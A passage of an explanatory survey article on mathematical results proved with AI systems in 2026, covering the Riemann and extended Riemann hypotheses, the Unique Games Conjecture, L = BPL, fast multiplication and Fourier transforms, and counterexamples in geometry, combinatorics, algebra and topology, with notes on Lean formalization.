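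2. An analytic argument deduces that no zero has a real part above 1/2. Such a zero would add a wave of height about x^β, with β greater than 1/2, and the wave would sooner or later push the sum above the bound. It is therefore enough to bound the sum from above.
3. The symmetry of the zeros then excludes real parts below 1/2, so that all the zeros in the strip lie on the line.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first part.

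The proof does not appear to use the quasi-Riemann theorem. Mathlib is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's Lean library, so the library does not import OpenAI's code. A later extension of his method to other number fields replaces the older, narrowing zero-free region with a fixed zero-free band. This indicates that the original proof needed only the older region. OpenAI's work may still have influenced his ideas. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day of the October release, and he says he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments against Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the higher order of vanishing.

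The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and run the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

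That certificate covers only Riemann's original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked all five main theorems, including the four on Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms and that checks with two kernels found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

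No one can yet read the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for the zeta function with the help of AI models, but its main inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Alpöge himself has said he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, on the day of Alpöge's release. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

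The November proof also improves the proven bound on the error in estimating the number of primes, because a 1976 result by Lowell Schoenfeld no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis. Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate Li(x) differs from the number of primes up to x by less than √x log x/(8π) once x is at least 2,657. For x = 10^24, this bound is about 2.2 × 10^12.

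### Extensions to other number fields

Every number field has its own version of the zeta function, the Dedekind zeta function. The extended Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of these functions in the critical strip have real part 1/2. Six days after the October release, Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved that none of these functions has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. The program AxiomProver generated the proof and verified it in Lean. Thorner followed the strategy of recent work on Artin's primitive root conjecture. The hardest part was formalizing an older theory of metaplectic forms, a type of highly symmetric function, for all number fields.

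Other bounds soon followed. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a revised version of Thorner's paper that excludes zeros with real part above 31/32. A separate paper, first posted on 20 October, lowers the limit to about 0.87489 for a larger class of functions. That class includes the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions, so for a month this bound slightly improved on the internal model's 7/8.

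On 29 November, Axiom Math (2026) extended Alpöge and Claude's method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The paper proves the extended hypothesis for totally real fields and CM fields. For example, the field generated by a root of x³ − 4x − 1 = 0 is totally real because all three roots of the equation are real. Adding the square root of a suitable negative number to a totally real field gives a CM field. The proof uses the bound of 31/32 throughout instead of the older zero-free region. The Lean version covers the deduction from three theorems in the literature but not the theorems themselves.

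The field generated by the cube root of 2 belongs to neither class, because x³ = 2 has one real solution and two complex ones. For that field, the October theorems exclude zeros near the edges of the strip, but Axiom Math's theorem does not show that the remaining zeros lie on the line.

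## Results in theoretical computer science: hard approximation, small memory and fast multiplication

Theoretical computer scientists study how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. The October release proves two of their main conjectures, the Unique Games Conjecture and L = BPL. The first implies that even a good approximate answer is hard to find for many optimization problems. The second means that random choices don't help a program with very little memory. Other manuscripts give theoretically faster ways to multiply whole numbers, multiply matrices and compute the Fourier transform.

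### NP-hard problems and approximate answers

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². For many problems, it is easy to check a solution but apparently hard to find one. In 3SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

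Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by giving a reduction from 3SAT. This is an efficient procedure that turns any list of conditions into an instance of the new problem whose answer shows whether the conditions have a solution. An efficient algorithm for the new problem would therefore give one for 3SAT.

When the best answer is too hard to find, one can look for a nearly optimal one. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the maximum is NP-hard, but assigning each point by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that cuts, on average, at least 0.878 of the maximum.

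Their algorithm first uses semidefinite programming to place the points on a high-dimensional sphere so that linked points are far apart. It then cuts the sphere in half at random. If two linked points are at an angle θ, the placement step counts their link as (1 − cos θ)/2, and the random cut separates them with probability θ/π. In a ring of five points, neighbours end up 144° apart. The placement step counts each link as about 0.905, and the cut separates each pair with probability 144/180 = 0.8. It therefore cuts four of the five links on average, which is the maximum possible. The ratio of θ/π to (1 − cos θ)/2 is smallest at about 134°, where it is 0.878.

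For decades nobody found an efficient algorithm with a better guarantee. In the 1990s Johan Håstad showed that a guarantee above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard to achieve, but nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could achieve one between the existing guarantee and 16/17.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Unique Games is a type of constraint puzzle. Suppose each of four unknowns a, b, p and q must be 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are

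p = a + 1,  q = a,  p = b,  q = b + 1.

If a = 0, then p = 1, so b = 1 and q = 2. But q = a requires q to be 0. Starting with a = 1 or a = 2 shifts every value by the same amount, so at most three of the four constraints can hold at once.

*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) uses the general definition, in which a unique game has two sets of unknowns and R possible labels. Each constraint links an unknown from one set to an unknown from the other and matches their labels one to one. The game is called "unique" because choosing a label for one unknown leaves exactly one acceptable label for the other. The value of a game is the largest share of its constraints that a single labelling can satisfy, which is 3/4 in the example.

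If a puzzle has a perfect solution, it can be found easily by trying each label for one unknown and following the constraints to all the others. This method fails if even 1% of the constraints must be violated, because following a single bad constraint gives wrong labels to all the unknowns derived from it.

In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for any small positive ε and δ, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles of value at least 1 − ε from puzzles of value at most δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, an algorithm only has to distinguish puzzles in which at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most 1% can. This case needs at least 100 labels, because with R labels, random guesses satisfy 1/R of the constraints on average.

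Max-Cut also has constraints of this kind, with two labels, and linked points must have different ones. In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible guarantee for Max-Cut. Their reduction turns each Unique Games puzzle into a network. If the puzzle is almost solvable, some cut contains about 84.5% of the links, and if it is almost unsolvable, no cut contains much more than 74.2%. The ratio of these percentages is 0.878, so an algorithm with any better guarantee could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

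### Earlier progress and a rumour in September

Many specialists doubted the conjecture. In 2008 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for puzzles whose constraints form a well-connected network. Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer later found an algorithm for all the puzzles that is much faster than trying every solution, though still not efficient.

The strongest evidence for Khot's conjecture was the 2-to-2 theorem, which Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed in 2018 after earlier work with Irit Dinur and Kindler. In a 2-to-2 game, each constraint matches pairs of labels with pairs of labels, so choosing a label for one unknown leaves two acceptable labels for the other. The theorem is that it is NP-hard to distinguish almost solvable 2-to-2 games from almost unsolvable ones. Randomly choosing one of the two ways to match each pair of labels turns such a game into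 a Unique Games puzzle, but makes about half the constraints fail. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish Unique Games puzzles of value about 1/2 from puzzles of value close to 0. The conjecture requires a value close to 1 instead of 1/2.

On 11 September 2026, Minzer, an MIT professor, heard from friends that OpenAI had proved the conjecture and might announce it any day, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had recently finished a related proof but were still writing it up. They posted a 95-page preprint three days later. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they explained in a note on the opening page that the mathematics was complete but the paper wasn't yet in the state they wanted.

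*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) concerns games in which up to four labels for one unknown can match the same label for another. It shows that telling the two kinds of game apart is NP-hard even with "perfect completeness", which means that the good games have a solution satisfying every constraint. This can't be true of Unique Games, where perfect solutions are easy to find when they exist. The result implies that if a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, finding a valid colouring is NP-hard even with any larger fixed number of colours. Earlier theorems had shown this only for up to five colours.

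OpenAI's October release includes the corresponding theorem for 2-to-1 games, which is stronger, and its own paper on colouring. But the MIT preprint came out three weeks earlier, and its proof was found independently of OpenAI's.

If the rumour was accurate, the internal model had proved the Unique Games Conjecture by 11 September, ten days before OpenAI announced its count of "more than 100" solved problems and twelve days before the date on the manuscript. Since OpenAI later published a proof, the conjecture is a strong candidate for one of those problems.

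### How the Unique Games proof works

The internal model's proof reduces 3SAT to Unique Games. For every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction turns a satisfiable list of conditions into a puzzle of value at least 1 − ε and an unsatisfiable list into one of value at most δ. The labels are strings of bits, and each constraint requires two labels to differ by a fixed string, like the constraints p = a + 1 and q = b + 1 in the example.

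Reductions of this kind usually replace each label of an earlier puzzle with a long table of values that encodes it. The entries of these tables become the unknowns of the new puzzle, and its constraints compare entries at related positions. Two things must then be true:

- Tables that encode a correct solution must pass nearly all the comparisons.
- Any tables that pass more than a small share of the comparisons must contain enough information to recover a good solution to the earlier puzzle.

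These requirements conflict. Correct tables easily pass a comparison between very similar positions, but bad tables may pass it too. The 2018 proof encoded labels with linear functions of bits. If a random change to the input affects such a function at all, it typically changes the function's value half the time. This is roughly why the 2018 theorem stopped at a value of 1/2.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the October results based on AI readings of the manuscripts, describes how the internal model got around this. The model replaced the linear encoding with a nonlinear function C that assigns a label to each position x in a larger space. Shifting a position by any label k shifts its label by k, so C(x + k) = C(x) + k. The model also found a random change a for which C(x + a) almost always equals C(x), although any large enough family of linear functions detects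 the change with probability at least 1/8.

Rounding down has similar properties for ordinary numbers. Adding 3 to 5.4 raises the rounded value from 5 to 8, but adding 0.01 to a random number rarely changes it. Strings of bits have no obvious counterpart to "adding 0.01". The model constructed one from a quadratic function that sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂), by nesting copies of the construction inside one another. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, pointed out to Aaronson that the resulting construction was neither of the two standard codes in this area.

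Correct tables pass nearly every comparison because the random change rarely affects C. Tables that contain no solution pass often only if they have a special structure that the linear functions reveal. A 2018 theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra showed how to recover labels from this structure, so the model could reuse it unchanged. Barak, Pravesh Kothari and Steurer had suggested in 2018 that a more complicated test might close the gap, but they couldn't combine it with the rest of a proof. The model kept the simpler test and changed the random noise.

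The proof is also consistent with Arora, Barak and Steurer's algorithm. If a reduction turns a formula of length n into a puzzle of length n^K and K is large, an algorithm that is fairly fast on the puzzle can still be very slow in terms of n. Xie finds that K grows extremely fast as the probability that the random change affects C gets smaller.

The theorem has been formalized in Lean. According to Xie, who did not compile the code, the formalization has 475 files and covers the full statement of the conjecture. It also proves from scratch the main earlier theorems that the argument needs, including the 2018 theorem and the PCP theorem, a 1990s result on which most proofs of hardness of approximation depend. The evidence is therefore stronger than for the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which has not been formalized.

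According to OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, the model was working on a different prompt, about the best guarantee that semidefinite programming can achieve, and proved the conjecture as a step in that work. The result may therefore not correspond to any of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI set.

### What the theorem means for optimization

The proof of the conjecture implies that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share of the maximum cut above 0.878. The internal model also proved this by a direct reduction that does not use Unique Games. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, this reduction starts from established theorems and applies even to simple networks in which every link counts equally.

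Vertex Cover has a similar threshold. The problem is to choose as few points as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. An easy method is to take any link with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat until no such link remains. Any solution must contain at least one end of each link taken, so the method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. Another of the internal model's manuscripts proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed factor below two. The 2-to-2 theorem had implied this only for factors below √2, or about 1.41.

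Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that the conjecture has the same kind of consequence for every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a fixed type as possible. If the conjecture is true, a standard algorithm based on semidefinite programming gives the best possible guarantee for each of these problems, unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. The proof of the conjecture turns this and many other conditional results into theorems.

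The theorem is mainly useful to researchers, who can stop looking for an efficient algorithm that always does better than 0.878. It does not make existing software slower or less accurate. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs of each size, and a program may do much better than 0.878 on networks that arise in practice.

### Random choices and very small memories

L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. The computer can reread the input as often as necessary but can't write on it. For a one-gigabyte file, n is about 8 billion bits and log₂ n is about 33. A small multiple of 33 bits can store several positions in the file and some counters, but not a page of text.

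BPL is the corresponding class for computers that can also toss a coin at each step. They must finish in a polynomial number of steps and give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. RL is similar, except that the computer may err only when the correct answer is "yes".

Random choices appear to help when memory is scarce. To find out whether a path connects two points in a network, an algorithm can walk at random from the starting point, storing only its current location and the number of steps taken. Researchers proved in 1979 that such a walk is very likely to reach every connected point within a polynomial number of steps. Twenty-six years later, in 2005, Omer Reingold found a method that uses the same amount of memory without randomness.

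The general conjecture, L = BPL, is that one can always remove the randomness without using significantly more memory. It was difficult to prove because a program may make far more coin tosses than it can store, so a computer with the same amount of memory can't go through every sequence of tosses.

Instead, one can calculate the probability that the program answers "yes". A program with so little memory has only polynomially many possible states. Suppose that in state A it tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads and moves to state B on tails. In B it answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. The probability of "yes" is 1/2 from B, and from A it is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In general, let p be the list of these probabilities, e the probabilities of answering "yes" immediately, and S the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another. Then p = e + Sp, so

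p = (I − S)⁻¹e,

where I is the identity matrix.

The table S is too large to store, so the computer recalculates entries as it needs them. One method is to square S repeatedly to find the probabilities for 2, 4, 8 and more steps. This takes about log n rounds, each needing about log n bits of memory, or (log n)² in total. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced this to (log n)^(3/2) in 1995. In 2021 William Hoza reduced it to (log n)^(3/2)/√(log log n), a bound that *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026) still cites for the general problem. Ignoring constant factors, if log n is 100, these methods use about 10,000, 1,000 and 390 bits, compared with 100 if L = BPL.

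Other researchers had come closer in special cases. In 2020 AmirMahdi Ahmadinejad and colleagues reached log n · log log n for "regular" programs, in which every state at one step has the same number of possible predecessors.

### How the proof removes the randomness

The internal model's proof simplifies the table of transitions instead of squaring it. In the example, one can remove the move from A to B by adding its contribution, 1/2 × 1/2, directly to A's chance of answering "yes". The proof works in stages, each of which makes changes like this across the whole table. If too much probability flows from one state to another, the proof splits the destination into several copies that share the flow.

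According to Xie, each stage divides the largest entry in the table by 2^H, where H is a parameter of the proof, and at most doubles the number of active states. The entries therefore shrink faster than the number of states grows. After a number of stages proportional to log n, the remaining transitions are small enough to handle directly, and the immediate probabilities contain most of the answer.

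The method must also avoid using new memory at each stage. Earlier methods stored a series of random seeds, which led to the bound of (log n)^(3/2). The new proof uses the same short seed for all its stages. The seed's length in bits is proportional to log n, so there are only polynomially many possible seeds, and a deterministic program can go through them one at a time.

The proof also uses catalytic computation, in which a program borrows memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards. This lets different parts of the calculation share one block of memory. According to Xie, one of the proof's possible innovations is a new way to compare two items in borrowed memory.

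OpenAI has formalized the statement L = RL = BPL in Lean for a standard model of computation, but the formalization omits the manuscript's numerical bounds and its explicit procedure for converting a randomized program into a deterministic one. Many of the definitions and lemmas in the Lean version have meaningless names, so a reader can check the final statement but will find the argument hard to follow. The theorem is unlikely to improve actual software, since the proof depends on a chain of eight constants that must each be sufficiently large.

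### Why n log n seemed to be the limit for multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then a 23-year-old student, found a faster method. To multiply 12 by 34, his method calculates 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The product has 3 hundreds, 21 − 3 − 8 = 10 tens and 8 ones, so it is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. This takes three multiplications instead of four. David Harvey of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that such methods replace some multiplications with additions, which are faster.

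The fastest methods use the Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (2026) works through the product of 1234 and 5678. Without carrying, the sums of digit products for each place, from the units upwards, are

32, 52, 61, 60, 34, 16 and 5.

The 52, for example, is 4 × 7 + 3 × 8. Carrying then gives 7,006,652. To find the seven sums quickly, one treats the digits as coefficients of two polynomials and evaluates each at eight special points. Multiplying the two values at each point gives the values of the product polynomial, and the inverse calculation recovers its coefficients, which are the seven sums. This takes eight multiplications of values instead of sixteen of digits. The calculation can use remainders on division by 337, because none of the sums can reach 337.

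Evaluating a polynomial at these special points is a Fourier transform. Each of its n outputs depends on all n inputs, so a direct calculation takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the inputs into even and odd positions, transforms each half and combines the results in about n steps. Repeating the split produces log₂ n levels with about n steps each, or about n log₂ n steps in total. For about a million inputs, this is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

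In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the Fourier transform to multiply n-bit numbers in about n log n log log n steps. According to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), a widely used software library for large numbers relies on their method. Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that multiplication was possible in about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven confirmed this in 2019 with an algorithm published in 2021 as *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. The algorithm reduces multiplication to a set of Fourier transforms in several dimensions whose sizes are all powers of two.

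Most experts thought multiplication could not be done in fewer than n log n steps, since the fast Fourier transform itself had needed that many for more than fifty years, but nobody had proved it. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* described a proof as a remaining challenge, and Murtagh (2026) still described the question as open that July in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*.

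### The October algorithms

The internal model's multiplication algorithm takes at most a constant times n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². The exponent of log n is therefore 0.999…984, with 54 nines before the 84. Another manuscript gives a similarly small improvement for the Fourier transform.

The gain has no practical use. Even if a number had one bit for every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), log₂ n would be only about 266, and dividing the number of steps by 266^ε would reduce it by less than one part in 10⁵⁴. To halve the number of steps, log₂ n itself would have to be 2^(2^182). These figures ignore the constant in front of the formula, which could make the new algorithm slower than the old one at all realistic sizes. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic".

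Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, argues that the improvement is enormous by the standards of the subject. Nearly fifty years of work brought the bound down from n log n log log n to n log n, saving a factor of log log n. The new algorithm saves a factor of (log n)^ε. This equals 2^(ε log log n), which is exponential in log log n, so it eventually exceeds the earlier saving however small ε is. More importantly, the algorithm shows that n log n is not a natural barrier, and Harvey suggests that researchers now look for the smallest possible exponent of log n.

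The algorithm builds directly on the one by Harvey and van der Hoeven, so Harvey was unusually well qualified to judge it. After studying it for two weeks, mostly through explanations from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, he thought the result was plausible but had not checked it in detail. As of 20 October he knew of no Lean proof, and he said that one would greatly increase his confidence. The multiplication result was therefore less well supported at that point than the Unique Games theorem or L = BPL.

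### The exact cost of the Fourier transform

On 24 November, OpenAI published a 41-page preprint that answers the question for the Fourier transform in a standard theoretical model. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), the smallest number of operations for N inputs is N√(log N), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of log N. The preprint proves that this many operations are enough and that no method in the model can use significantly fewer.

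The model of computation is the linear circuit, in which each operation multiplies two available numbers by fixed constants and adds the results. Any constants are allowed, and the circuit can reuse its intermediate results. For N = 2²⁰, or about a million inputs, the number of operations falls by a factor of about √(log₂ N) = √20 ≈ 4.5, ignoring constant factors and the small extra powers. This is a far larger gain than in October, though the ignored factors could easily cancel it at such sizes.

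The lower bound is at least as remarkable as the faster method, because nobody had previously proved that linear circuits with unrestricted constants need more than some fixed multiple of N operations to compute the Fourier transform. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that they need about N log N operations if the constants stay below a fixed limit. The faster method does not contradict his result, because its circuits must use constants that grow with N. Large constants can magnify rounding errors, which is another reason not to expect the method to speed up the Fourier transforms in phones or medical scanners.

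OpenAI formalized the November result in Lean, and an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the proof. Since N√(log N) is smaller than the October bound, the formal proof also confirms that linear circuits can do better than N log N, but it doesn't confirm the multiplication algorithm. *What AI math is like* links to an article on the November theorem to support the view that the October multiplication algorithm is already suboptimal. However, the linear circuit bound counts each operation on a number as one step, while the multiplication bound counts operations on individual bits. Large constants have many bits, so a faster circuit does not automatically give a faster way to multiply.

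### Multiplying matrices

The internal model also improved the bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers). The usual method takes about n³ steps. In 1969, Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying this repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix takes about n^2.81 steps. Later researchers lowered the exponent to 2.371177. The October release lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25.

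Earlier records generally came from increasingly elaborate versions of the same approach. The new proof is only 13 pages long and, Xie explains, doesn't construct an algorithm. It uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, in which a family of numerical measures describes how hard a multiplication problem is. If every measure is small enough, a fast algorithm must exist. The model bounded all the measures at once by comparing matrix multiplication with polynomial multiplication. Xie identifies 2026 work by Josh Alman and Li, which the manuscript doesn't cite, as a template for this approach.

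The theorem is formalized for matrices of complex numbers. It guarantees that for any exponent above 9/4, some algorithm achieves that exponent on large enough matrices, but the proof does not give a matrix size at which the new method would beat existing ones.

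## Results in geometry, topology, algebra, analysis and combinatorics

The October release also covers most other fields of pure mathematics and some of mathematical physics. Xie's survey includes many of its best-known results, including counterexamples to conjectures by Karol Borsuk and Hugo Hadwiger.

### Geometry: Borsuk's conjecture in nine dimensions

The diameter of a set is the greatest distance between two of its points. In 1933 Borsuk asked whether every bounded set in d-dimensional space can be divided into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. In the plane, two pieces are not enough for an equilateral triangle, because its three corners are a full diameter apart and each piece can contain only one of them.

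Karol Borsuk asked in 1933 whether every bounded set of more than one point in n-dimensional space can be divided into n + 1 parts of smaller diameter. The answer is yes in two and three dimensions. Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai proved in 1993 that the answer is no in very high dimensions, and by 2014 mathematicians had counterexamples in every dimension from 64 upwards. The internal model found one in dimension 9, which also gives one in every higher dimension. Dimensions 4 to 8 remain open.

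The counterexample represents each line through the origin of four-dimensional space by a point in nine-dimensional space. A vector u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) of length 1 along the line gives a four-by-four table of the products uᵢuⱼ, which determines the point. Reversing u changes none of the products, so each line has exactly one table. Because the table is symmetric, the four entries on the diagonal and the six above it determine the rest. The diagonal entries add up to 1, so nine numbers are enough to determine the table.

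If one treats the entries as coordinates, the tables of two lines at an angle θ are √2 sin θ apart. This distance is at most √2, and equals √2 only when the lines are perpendicular. A piece of smaller diameter therefore can't contain the tables of two perpendicular lines. If Borsuk's conjecture were true in nine dimensions, ten such pieces would be enough to cover the tables of all the lines.

The same construction gives no counterexample for lines in two or three dimensions. The tables for lines in the plane form a circle, which needs three pieces, as Borsuk expected. The tables for lines in ordinary space lie in five dimensions, where the conjecture allows six pieces, and six are enough. Each line can be put in a piece with the nearest of the six axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, and two lines in the same piece are then never more than about 70.5° apart.

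To show that ten pieces are too few in four dimensions, the model first blurs their boundaries by giving each line ten weights, one per piece. Two perpendicular lines never both have a positive weight for the same piece. The model then extends the weights from lines to all symmetric four-by-four matrices. Such a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, by positive or negative amounts. The model adds the weights from the positive directions and subtracts those from the negative ones. Because these directions are perpendicular, the two contributions fall on different pieces and can't cancel.

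This gives a continuous map from a nine-dimensional sphere of matrices to a sphere of lists of ten numbers, and it sends opposite points to opposite points. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Borsuk also proved in 1933, no such map exists if the second sphere has a lower dimension than the first. This rules out nine pieces or fewer. With ten pieces, both spheres have dimension nine and the theorem gives no contradiction.

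The model therefore had to study the borderline case. It showed that if ten pieces were enough, then whenever four of them met, the other six would have to fit together like the six icosahedral pieces. No arrangement of ten pieces does this everywhere, so at least eleven are needed and the conjecture is false.

OpenAI formalized the result in 275 files, 145 of which cover the cases in the last step. The counterexample is an infinite set, and the proof does not extract a finite counterexample from it. Borsuk's question for finite sets in nine dimensions is still open.

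### Combinatorics: Hadwiger's conjecture

If linked points in a network must have different colours, then t points that are all linked to one another need t colours. Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that every network needing t colours contains a looser version of this pattern, with t separate connected groups of points and at least one link between any two groups. Mathematicians had proved this for t up to 6, and the case t = 5 is equivalent to the four-colour theorem for maps.

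The internal model proved that Hadwiger's conjecture is false for large networks. In its counterexamples, any three points include a linked pair, so no colour can appear on more than two points, and a network with m points needs at least m/2 colours. If the conjecture were true, the network would contain at least m/2 groups.

At most m/3 groups can have three or more points each, so reaching m/2 requires many groups of one or two points. In the model's networks, these small groups use at most about m/50 points between them. Even if every small group is a single point, the total is at most about

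m/50 + (m − m/50)/3 ≈ 0.347m,

which is well below m/2.

It is hard to keep small groups rare without creating three mutually unlinked points. The model gives each point random data of zeros and ones, and leaves two points unlinked only when their data satisfy certain equations. Three points can never all be unlinked, because adding their equations would give 0 = 1. A separate argument based on entropy, a measure of randomness, shows that some choice of the data also avoids too many small groups.

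OpenAI formalized this theorem too, but nobody has an explicit network that violates the conjecture. In the proof, m is a power of two whose exponent is more than a trillion. Illingworth and Steiner disproved a stronger version of Hadwiger's conjecture on 28 September, a week before OpenAI released the counterexample, but their result did not settle the original conjecture.

### Algebra: Thompson's group F

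Richard Thompson introduced the group F in 1965. Each of its elements is a way to stretch and squeeze the interval from 0 to 1. For example, one element shrinks the first half onto the first quarter, moves the third quarter onto the second quarter, and stretches the last quarter over the second half. In general, an element cuts the interval into parts by repeated halving and stretches or shrinks each part by a power of two, keeping the parts in order.

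A group is amenable if it has finite subsets that barely change when one applies any given element to all their members. The integers are amenable. For example, adding 1 to every number from 1 to 1,000 changes the set only by replacing 1 with 1,001. In a group that isn't amenable, every finite subset changes substantially under some element from a fixed finite list.

In 1979, Ross Geoghegan asked whether F is amenable. The usual way to prove that a group is not amenable is to find two elements that satisfy no equation with each other, but Matthew Brin and Craig Squier proved in 1985 that F has no such pair. Several mathematicians announced proofs, some that F is amenable and some that it is not, which turned out to contain mistakes. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT.

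The internal model proved in five pages that F is not amenable. The proof's main tool is a function that Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld published in 1983. It maps an infinite-dimensional ball to itself and moves every point by at least a fixed distance, without stretching any distance by more than a fixed factor. No such function exists for a finite-dimensional ball, because every continuous function from that ball to itself leaves some point where it is.

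The model colours each way of dividing the interval with a point of this ball. To find a division's colour, it averages the colours of many smaller divisions inside it and then applies f. An element of F can carry any two separated subintervals, in order, onto any other two. If F were amenable, averaging over one of its nearly unchanging sets would therefore give almost the same result for all such pairs. With enough smaller divisions, this would produce a point that f hardly moves, but no such point exists.

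According to Xie, the Lean version defines F from scratch and states the full theorem. Some of the release's other Lean files cover less than the paper they accompany. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that have it doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of them concerns Christer Lech's 1960 conjecture about a number that measures how complicated a singular point is. The main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary in the paper, not the conjecture itself.

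### Topology: the Hilbert–Smith conjecture

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, as the surface of a ball does. The rotations of a ball form a Lie group, meaning that they vary smoothly. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, in effect, whether continuity alone makes a group of transformations smooth. By the early 1950s, mathematicians had shown that the answer is yes for groups considered on their own. The Hilbert–Smith conjecture, named after Hilbert and Paul Smith, would extend this result to groups that move the points of a manifold. Under the conjecture, every such group that is locally compact is a Lie group.

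Proving the conjecture only requires excluding the group of p-adic integers. For a prime p, this group consists of the positions of an odometer with infinitely many wheels, each with p digits. Adding 1 repeatedly never returns the odometer to its starting position, but after pᵏ steps the first k wheels show their original digits. If this group acted on a manifold, taking pᵏ steps at once would move points less and less as k grew, however often one repeated the move. In a Lie group, by contrast, repeating a small movement eventually produces a large one.

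John Pardon ruled out such actions in three dimensions in 2013, and the internal model's proof rules them out in every dimension. It shows that, for a given dimension, the possible values of a quantity called a signature are all multiples of some fixed fraction 1/L. A p-adic action would split a signature of 4 into pᵏ equal parts, for any k. When pᵏ is greater than 4L, each part is nonzero but smaller than 1/L, so it cannot be a multiple of 1/L.

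Most of the proof is devoted to defining the signature for such an action. The points that an action of the p-adic integers carries into one another may form an extremely irregular space, to which the usual definitions do not apply. The model replaces them with a theory that allows arbitrary continuous maps. The proof has no Lean version, and Xie lists several steps in the new theory that need close examination.

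On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers on another famous question about manifolds, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers describe spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere topologically but have a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof for one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

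### Analysis: Kakeya sets in four dimensions

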